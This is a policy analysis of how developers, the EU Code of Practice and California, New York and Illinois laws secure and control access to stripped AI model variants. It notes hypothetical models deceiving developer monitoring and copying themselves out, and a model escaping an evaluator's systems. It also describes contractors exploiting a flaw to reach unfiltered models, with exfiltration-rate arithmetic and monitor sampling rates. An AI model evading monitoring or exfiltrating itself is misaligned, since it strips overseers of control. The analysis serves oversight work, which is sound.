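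Suppose a company keeps an uplift-tuned variant under ordinary security for 45 days before moving it to stronger security. Using invented figures, say the yearly chance of theft is 5% under ordinary security and 2% under stronger security. The chance of theft over those 45 days is then about 0.62%, instead of 0.25% under the stronger security. If theft of the variant would do 1,300 units of harm, as in the earlier example, the delay adds about 4.8 units of expected harm. Keeping the variant for two more months under the stronger security would add about as much. A company that deletes its variants soon after testing could therefore take most of its risk before the move.

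On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had begun to isolate test environments and improve the encryption of weights during Astra's development. It then paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements, although the classification was still preliminary.

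Astra was an ordinary model headed for release, not a variant made for testing, but the order of events would be the same for a variant. The case shows that a company can tighten security before a model's classification is final. It also shows that some work on Astra had not met the stricter requirements, since otherwise OpenAI would have had nothing to pause. Later in August, a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

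The Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards and security controls during development if a model has reached Critical capability or OpenAI forecasts that it will. It doesn't list those controls, but OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified them. The framework also leaves unclear whether being unable to rule out Critical capability counts as forecasting it. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions that OpenAI has in the past treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so again.

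Another way to close the gap is to tie protection to a model's stage of development instead of its test scores. OpenAI has moved in that direction since August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on the model's behaviour. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not have finished their safety training. A stripped variant in the research stage would get that stage's protections before anyone had scored it. But these measures mainly contain running models, so a company could apply them and still store the weights carelessly.

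Strict protection from the start also takes money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that makes dozens of short-lived variants has a reason to wait for evidence before giving each one its best protection.

OpenAI may make the new practice binding. It announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would cover some uplift-tuned variants during training if OpenAI counts a tuning run as a frontier run.

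### A variant that crosses a threshold its parent does not

The usual mechanism gives the whole family one security level, which can be too low for an uplift-tuned variant. If *c* stands for a version's dangerous capability and *T* for the threshold, the difficult case is

*c*(parent) < *T* ≤ *c*(variant).

Anthropic's 2025 policy partly allowed for this by requiring testers to leave some headroom when they judged a parent model, in case someone stole it and improved it. But the headroom covered only "widely accessible" techniques, which a moderately resourced group could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A developer has both, and OpenAI, for instance, used internal material to tune gpt-oss towards biology.

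Suppose the threshold is 70 points on some test, the parent model scores 50, and testers add 10 points for improvements a thief could make. The parent's adjusted score is then 60, so it stays under ordinary security. If the developer's own tuning raises a variant's score to 75, the variant needs ASL-3 protection even though the parent does not. The 2025 policy supported that result if "model" included the variant, because it set conditions for storing any model.

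But the policy might not have led anyone to check. It required a new comprehensive assessment when a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. A short tuning run takes far less than six months and uses very little computing. The run in the earlier example, at 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, would add about two millionths to the computing used for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no precise measure for gains from fine-tuning. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order an assessment at any time.

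OpenAI deals with modified models in a footnote. A model that it fine-tunes from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe" that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for most fine-tuning, but it leaves unclear when the exception begins for an uplift-tuned variant. OpenAI makes such a variant to find out whether capability will increase, so it could treat that purpose as sufficient reason to apply High security from the start. It could also wait for the test scores, particularly if it expects the tuning to fail.

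OpenAI's framework itself calls for such variants in some cases. Testers should match the access that attackers will have, and OpenAI's example is fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. The tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold. If they had crossed it, OpenAI would have discovered after weeks of training that it had a High model.

OpenAI can choose to classify a specialised version of a model separately. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, up from High for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Releasing GPT-6 Cyber as a product for vetted customers gave OpenAI a clear occasion to classify it. A variant with the same abilities that never left the company would have no release to prompt a classification.

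### Flexible wording or a gap?

One can argue that the frameworks already cover stripped variants and that naming them would add nothing. "Model weights" is a broad phrase that includes the weights of a helpful-only version. The 2025 Anthropic policy even required strict protocols for copies of weights at its lowest security level. The frameworks also exist to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, and a stripped variant has those capabilities without the refusals. Developers keep inventing new kinds of variant, so a list could leave out next year's most dangerous one, while general wording lets the responsible officers include it.

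The main objection to relying on flexible wording is that those officers decide inside the company what it means. At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases. Either could decide that a test version is not a deployment, and the public might never learn of it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, makes a related complaint about OpenAI's safeguards in general. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

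OpenAI's wording gives this objection some support. The Preparedness Framework explicitly mentions a variant with negligible refusals, so OpenAI knew that such versions exist, but the document mentions it only as a way to measure capability. But it also requires security for High models during development, which would make little sense if the requirement excluded the versions that OpenAI develops and tests.

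The two views differ mainly on whether the protections apply to weights or to deployments. For a helpful-only version of a model that has already crossed a threshold, the weights-based reading is clearly better, and a company that stored such a version on a poorly protected server would have trouble reconciling that with its own framework. For an uplift-tuned variant of a weaker parent, the deployment-based rules leave the company a real choice about how to protect it, and the company makes that choice before there are test results anyone could use to challenge it.

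A short rule would remove most of the doubt by requiring developers to give every version, including those made only for tests, the protection appropriate to the highest capability they think it might reach, until testing shows that less is enough. This would require little extra work for helpful-only variants, which can share their parent model's storage. For an uplift-tuned variant of a weak model, however, the developer would have to build strong security for a file that may turn out to be harmless.

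## What do US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois regulate the most powerful AI models, but none sets a security standard for stripped variants. Their laws require the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. If a thief copies a stripped variant, these laws generally do not require the developer to report it until someone is hurt.

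### Three laws from one template

Only California's law was in force in early December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect the same day as New York's act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The most demanding parts of the Illinois law start a year later.

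The Illinois law closely tracks the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so most of what follows applies in all three states. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
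| What the published framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
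| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

### Does fine-tuning count towards the threshold?

The laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

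The computing used to train a parent model therefore counts toward its variant's total. If training the parent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and removing its refusals took 2.4 × 10¹⁹, the variant's total is just over 3 × 10²⁶ and the law covers it. Further training can also take a variant over the threshold when its parent falls below. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to make it better at hacking. The variant's total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the variant but not the parent.

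The rule may miss early snapshots. A helpful-only snapshot saved after 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, even if the finished model later passes it, so the developer could argue that its framework need not cover the snapshot yet. But one could also treat the snapshot as part of a model still in training, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

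SB 53 probably covers adapters too, as the EU's Code does. The law defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine the output. An adapter's numbers fit that definition once they are loaded.

An outside evaluator who fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a frontier developer under California or New York law, because the definition depends on the computing power that the evaluator itself has used or intends to use. Illinois defines the term more loosely, but even there, only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must publish a framework.

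### Securing the weights

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address ten topics, including cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use the same words.

Like the EU's Code, the three laws do not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that a company sells online. There is little doubt that it covers a helpful-only, refusal-removed or uplift-tuned variant, which the public can neither download nor use. The doubt remains for a safeguards-off configuration, which has the same weights as the model on sale. The laws cover an uplift-tuned version of an open-weight model more clearly than the EU's Code does, provided the version is above the computing threshold.

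The reference to internal parties makes no exception for staff who work with weights, unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy. "Modification" also covers an engineer who strips a model's refusals without permission. But an employee who asks a helpful-only variant for a weapon design has not modified or transferred anything, so only the rules on internal use can apply.

### Catastrophic risk from internal use

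Another of the ten topics is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have evaded its developer's or user's control, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

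SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, so a dangerous stripped variant can create such a risk even while it sits unused on a server. Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 has no general exclusion for testing before release.

The definition excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore argue that a textbook already contains what a thief could learn from its variant, but not that Kimi K3 or another open model already provides it. The exemption in the EU's Code, by contrast, depends on open models.

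The laws do not define "internal use". Testing by a company's own staff fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but a developer could argue that using a model means putting it to work, and that testing is part of "development", which the definition of catastrophic risk lists separately. That reading would be strained for a variant that staff query every day, but more plausible for a snapshot that a developer runs through a single benchmark.

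Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state will learn about helpful-only models from these summaries only if the company has assessed their risks, such as misuse by staff.

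### Lending a variant to an outside evaluator

California and New York do not count giving someone access to a model as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to those purposes. A developer can therefore give an outside testing laboratory a helpful-only variant without publishing the transparency report required when deploying a new or substantially modified model.

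Despite the exclusion, the framework's security topic still applies to a copy on the evaluator's machines, because it covers unreleased weights whether or not the developer has deployed them. The exclusion covers only evaluation. A company that gives vetted customers a version with fewer safeguards so that they can find flaws in their own software, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is supplying it for use and has therefore deployed it.

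When a large developer launches the parent model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. That summary may include results from a stripped variant, but the developer does not have to disclose whether the variant still exists.

### From published framework to penalty

A large developer must publish, implement and comply with a framework. If it fails to comply with its framework, California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone stole or misused a model.

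In its governance framework, for example, OpenAI promises to encrypt "unreleased model weights", the phrase the statutes use. If OpenAI kept a helpful-only version of a covered model unencrypted, that could be a violation by itself. Anthropic's non-binding roadmap goals would be harder to enforce.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company that describes modest protections and provides them has complied. This gives developers a reason to promise less. New York's law requires detail, which should make vague frameworks harder to defend, but it does not prohibit weak protections. A developer can also lower its protections later without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

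The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to encrypt all its unreleased weights while knowingly leaving its test variants unencrypted would have trouble relying on that exception.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer stored ten variants in breach of its framework and the court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. If the court counted them as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in any of the three states. The penalty provisions apply only to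 large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that must report incidents faces no penalty under them for failing to report.

An Attorney General may also never learn how a company stores its variants. Developers can redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, although they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An employee is the most likely source of this information. California and Illinois protect staff who report a violation if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and this should cover many of the people who test dangerous capabilities. The RAISE Act has no such provision.

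### Would a theft have to be reported?

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term almost identically. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". On that ground, a developer therefore does not have to report the theft of an uplift-tuned variant that could help someone make a pathogen if the thief has not yet used it.

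| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| An employee copies a helpful-only variant and nobody is hurt | No |
| A thief uses the variant to make a weapon that injures one person | Yes |
| The stolen variant carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage but injures nobody | Yes, if it acted without meaningful human oversight |
| A variant deceives the developer's monitoring and copies itself out | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to elicit such deception |

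Theft of a model's weights by a person is not reportable until it causes harm. If the model itself copies those weights out of the developer's systems, the incident can be reportable earlier, because a separate category covers models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls.

Reports are therefore long delayed in the cases where a warning would help most. Suppose a thief takes a variant in March 2027 and a person is injured with its help on 1 September. If the developer connects the injury to the theft on 10 September, its report is due by 13 September in New York and Illinois and by 25 September in California, about six months after the theft. A 24-hour deadline applies only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

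An ordinary theft of a model's weights is not itself a catastrophe under these laws, because the model has to have caused the loss through one of the three kinds of conduct. A model that exfiltrated itself might meet that requirement. The laws count intangible property, and the weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion, but the developer would still have its own copy, and the laws exclude any fall in the value of the developer's shares.

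California's whistleblower rules use a broader definition, which includes a theft of model weights that causes property loss. This definition determines which employees the rules protect, but does not add to what the company must report.

The AI Office is stricter because it treats exfiltration of weights as a serious incident in its own right. New York could move closer to this approach without a new statute. According to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, the office that administers the law may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A developer could also promise in its framework to report every theft, and that promise would be enforceable.

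New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a variant counts as a separate model, the law may not cover one that a company makes and tests entirely in California, even if customers in New York use the parent model.

### What Illinois auditors could check

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

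The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires the developer to follow its framework. An auditor could therefore ask for a list of all unreleased weights, pick several stripped variants, and compare their encryption and access logs with what the developer promised. The auditor could also check whether the developer's assessments of internal use included its helpful-only models. The developer must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents, but it may require them to work on its premises and forbid copying.

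Such an audit would have limits. If a company's framework requires only weak protections, an auditor who finds weak protections has found no violation. The report has to describe whether the company has "substantially complied", so one badly stored variant among forty might be reported only as a deviation, and only if the auditor considers it material. The audit need not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. The law also does not expressly give auditors the right to run the models themselves.

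The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders may therefore learn that an auditor found a problem with unreleased weights, but not which variant it concerned.

### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

No federal statute had pre-empted (overridden) these laws by the start of December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a new federal statute could end some or all of its duties.

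President Trump has tried to limit state regulation by other means. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The order did not suspend any state law. States can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks a particular law or provision (Farmer, 2026, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*). Only Congress can pre-empt state law, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

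In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would bar states from regulating AI development, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Such a standard would directly threaten these three laws, because securing a test variant is part of development. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced that act before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and xAI. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

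Another September executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It changed no statute and placed no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On the same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, is a more serious prospect. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. Its original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the three areas in which the state laws affect stripped variants. The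 bill's effect on those laws would depend largely on whether "new" includes duties that a state had already enacted.

One of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and her party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January. Under her version, Illinois could probably keep its audits if the federal ones were weaker, and a state could still require developers to report a stolen variant even if no one had been hurt yet.

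## Who may use a stripped variant, and under what controls?

A developer that has secured the weights of a stripped variant must still decide who may query it. The EU's Code has detailed rules on access to weights but covers querying mostly through general duties. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that tens of thousands of contractors had used its models without a key protection for eleven months, although nobody had stolen any weights.

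### Why secure storage does not stop misuse

Even when encryption and copying alarms work perfectly, they protect only the model file, and a tester can collect instructions for a weapon without touching that file by sending requests to the model.

Limits on output don't solve this, because the weights are so much larger than a dangerous answer. Suppose an interface sends out at most 400 bytes of text a second, or about 100 tokens. Smuggling the 800-gigabyte model of the earlier example out through that interface would take

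800 × 10⁹ / 400 = 2 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 63 years. A 5,000-word laboratory protocol is about 30 kilobytes and would take 75 seconds. A limit strict enough to hold back the protocol would also make the variant useless for testing.

A developer also can't rely on a system prompt, the text a model processes before the user's request, to restrict how a stripped variant is used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reports that in tests, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused requests even when the system prompt told it to. A system prompt is therefore unlikely to keep a biology tester from using such a variant for hacking. The developer would do better to leave its hacking classifiers on during the biology tests.

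The other controls concern the users, and the risk depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of seriously misusing the variant. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.005% with 50 users and about 5% with 50,000. Vetting can lower the risk per person, and logs can show afterwards what someone asked.

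### What the Code requires

Appendix 4.3 of the Code (Samwald et al.) covers "interface-access" to unreleased weights while a model is running. The Code requires the developer to explicitly authorise each person and program with such access, and only those that need it. The developer must enforce this with multi-factor login and check the authorisations at least every six months.

Six months is much longer than most tests take. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a tester could finish in four weeks and keep a working account for another five months. An expiry date on each account would prevent this.

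The developer must also check any software interface that can reach the weights for vulnerabilities and leaks. This requires either a thorough review by a security team or an automated review that meets at least the highest standard the company uses for other sensitive code. Evaluation scripts deserve particular attention because researchers may write them quickly for a single test. The developer must then harden the interfaces, for example with output limits, and restrict how many people can use any unhardened ones. Those people may well include engineers who fine-tune a variant directly on a research server.

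It is unclear whether Appendix 4.3 covers a tester who can only send prompts. The appendix probably concerns people and software that could read, copy or leak the weights. A broader reading would treat anyone who uses a model as having access to its weights through an interface. If "unreleased" weights include those of a model sold online, as in the Code's third draft, that reading would require the developer to authorise every paying customer individually and decide whether each one needs access, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

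Other parts of the Code cover the prompt-only tester. Commitment 6 applies to unauthorised access in general, so the developer has to keep intruders out of a tester's account, but this does not protect against an authorised tester with bad intentions. Commitment 5 is more useful here because it requires safety mitigations that keep the model's risks acceptable throughout its lifecycle, and it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example. A helpful-only variant has few refusals and often runs without classifiers, so a short list of vetted users may be the main safety mitigation left.

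Appendix 4.4 adds duties to vet and train people. Point (1) requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. This covers an engineer who removes a model's refusals and an administrator who grants access to the stored files, but not a contractor who can only send prompts, even though that contractor could get dangerous answers from a helpful-only variant. A developer can extend the checks voluntarily, at little cost if only a few dozen people use the variant.

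Under point (2), the developer must provide training on how to recognise and report insider threats. Misuse of a stripped variant is hard to recognise because it can look like authorised testing. A biosecurity tester is supposed to ask about pathogens, so a filter that flags such questions will flag all of the tester's work. A colleague who knows the test plan is more likely to notice questions outside it.

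### Conditions for outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 normally requires that independent outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, test the model before release. These evaluators must have relevant expertise and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it.

External evaluators get the same adequate access as the developer's own testers, subject to the security measures that Appendix 3.4 requires for heightened access. Appendix 3.5 expressly preserves the background checks in Appendix 4.4(1), so an evaluator's employees must still pass those checks before they can access the weights.

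Measure 3.5 requires outside access to continue after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, that version's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Models that are as safe as an earlier reference model are exempt.

The measure allows the number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures to differ between these kinds of access. For example, a developer could let fifty groups study its product but only three study the helpful-only version, on isolated accounts. The developer must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, which makes it harder to exclude a critic without giving a reason. But the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate".

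The developer can provide access in several ways, which differ mainly in who holds the copy:

| Form of access | Who holds the copy? | What the evaluator can do | Who must secure the weights under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online interface (API) | Developer | Send prompts, and fine-tune if the developer offers it | Developer |
| Work on the developer's premises | Developer | Also study the model's internal signals | Developer |
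| Developer's hardware at the evaluator's site | Evaluator has the machine, developer can keep control of it | Depends on how the developer sets up the machine | Developer, with the evaluator's help |
| Transfer of the weights | Evaluator | Anything, including unlimited fine-tuning | Developer, although it no longer controls the copy |

Measure 3.5 lists the first three as possible forms of access. It also lists publishing the weights, which would make no sense for a helpful-only version of a closed model. It does not mention a private transfer, but it probably doesn't rule one out, because the list covers how developers "may" provide access.

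A developer that hands over a copy of a stripped variant keeps its duty under Commitment 6, even though it does not run the machine that holds the copy. An independent evaluator has usually not signed the Code, so its obligations come mostly from its contract. If the evaluator loses the file, the developer has to answer to the AI Office and can at best claim damages from the evaluator. The contract should therefore let the developer inspect the machine and should specify who may log in. The test environment also needs rules, because a model can get out of an evaluator's systems without human help.

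An API avoids most of this but works less well for research on a model's internals. Appendix 3.4 provides, where appropriate, for access to raw outputs such as logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the logits for one token take up 200 kilobytes, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. At 100 tokens a second, the interface would have to allow 20 megabytes of output a second. An intruder who controlled the server could send out the 800-gigabyte model at that rate in about 11 hours, compared with 63 years under a text-only limit. For this kind of work, it is safer to bring the evaluators to the developer's building and keep the data there.

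Logging is a more difficult control because Appendix 3.5 forbids the developer to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This is probably because a developer who sees the questions could prepare its next model for them. But those records are also the best way to detect an evaluator who misuses the variant. After release, Measure 3.5 lets the developer store and analyse results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but not train on them without permission.

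Before release, the developer and evaluator could agree that the developer stores encrypted logs and the evaluator holds the key. A third party could demand the key if there were evidence of misuse. The developer would then have a record without seeing the test questions. If the developer instead required full access to the logs as a condition of testing, the evaluator would formally consent but have little choice.

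### The gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the replies, then use this "human feedback" in training. In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting its models with classifiers that filter out bioweapons content. Those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises the Risk Report Anthropic published on 14 August. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges.

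Outside vendors had vetted these people, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated weapon-makers in its risk scenarios. It also concluded that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to provoke harmful answers).

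The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. Normally, a classifier that detects a dangerous exchange blocks it and records a warning for reviewers. The setting turned off both, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also explains. Reviewers received no warnings that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic could investigate later only because it had kept the transcripts.

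This was a safeguards-off configuration, so any trained refusals remained. Nobody stole a model. The contractors were producing training data, not measuring dangerous capabilities, but capability testers often use models in the same configuration. In the earlier formula, the gap left the theft term unchanged and raised the misuse term, because many more people could use the model without classifiers.

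Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could be put to both good and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

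The review suggests that widespread misuse was unlikely, but it is weakest on red-teaming, where a malicious person hired for the work would have had an excuse for asking about weapons. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, about 8%. If five of the 378 had been real attempts, a random sample of that size would have missed all five about two times out of three. The fact that conversations were short is also only partly reassuring, since someone could spread a project over many of them. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was unsure whether even a single session might be enough to help a non-expert.

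In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe involving known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Because of the discovery, it revised that February rating to "low" in August, explaining that the earlier report had not considered the human-feedback platforms. A separate increase attracted more attention. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

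Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other, similar gaps it doesn't know about. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this the right worry, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect very large numbers of exchanges. The February report describes regular tests in which Anthropic sent identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests evidently did not include the contractors' platforms, which shows how a gap can escape notice.

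The Code's access rules might not have caught the gap either. A check every six months would have happened at least once in eleven months, but it would have helped only if it covered who could use a model without classifiers, not just who could reach the weights. The Code also would not have required background checks on these contractors. Commitment 5 is a better basis for action because Anthropic was relying on the classifiers to keep the risk acceptable. Measure 4.1 also requires a developer's safety margin to allow for someone deactivating a mitigation.

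An outside tip revealed a second problem on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time, running without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, but they did get unauthorised access to a model, which Commitment 6 is meant to prevent.

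### What developers disclose about their controls

Anthropic's rules for customers who need exemptions from its classifiers were much stricter than those for the contractors. In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work before adjusting safeguards, and it named safety testing as a possible reason for adjusting them. By May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was checking whether an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. Approved users could get exemptions from particular classifier actions, but Anthropic monitored them and could turn the classifiers back on.

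By February 2026, the largest exemptions were for a life-sciences company, which could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and for US government users with security clearances on isolated classified networks. A few hundred other people were exempt. Since November 2025, Anthropic had exempted only those employees of large organisations who demonstrably needed it, instead of everyone in the organisation. Tens of thousands of contractors were using its models without biological classifiers while it tightened these rules.

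Anthropic also restricts the uses of its helpful-only variants. It uses them to test dangerous capabilities, to write training examples for classifiers and to play users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests of other models. It does not generally use them for ordinary advice or in Claude Code, its programming tool. Reviewers can check a variant's logs against a rule like this, because a request for help with routine programming would be out of place there.

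The company's strictest access controls protect the weights. They include two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, as ai.rud.is reports from the August document. Requiring a colleague's approval makes sense when an engineer wants to copy a file but would be impractical for every query to a model. The equivalent for queries would be two-person approval of a tester's account and the purpose of the test, with a later review of the logs.

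Anthropic monitors its internal traffic, but mainly for misbehaviour by the model rather than the user. It samples only about 0.02% of ordinary requests that involve no tools, and does so inconsistently. At that rate, if an employee sent 1,000 such requests, there would be about an 18% chance that even one was sampled. According to thezvi, most unmonitored traffic is still logged, so Anthropic could investigate if it had another reason for suspicion.

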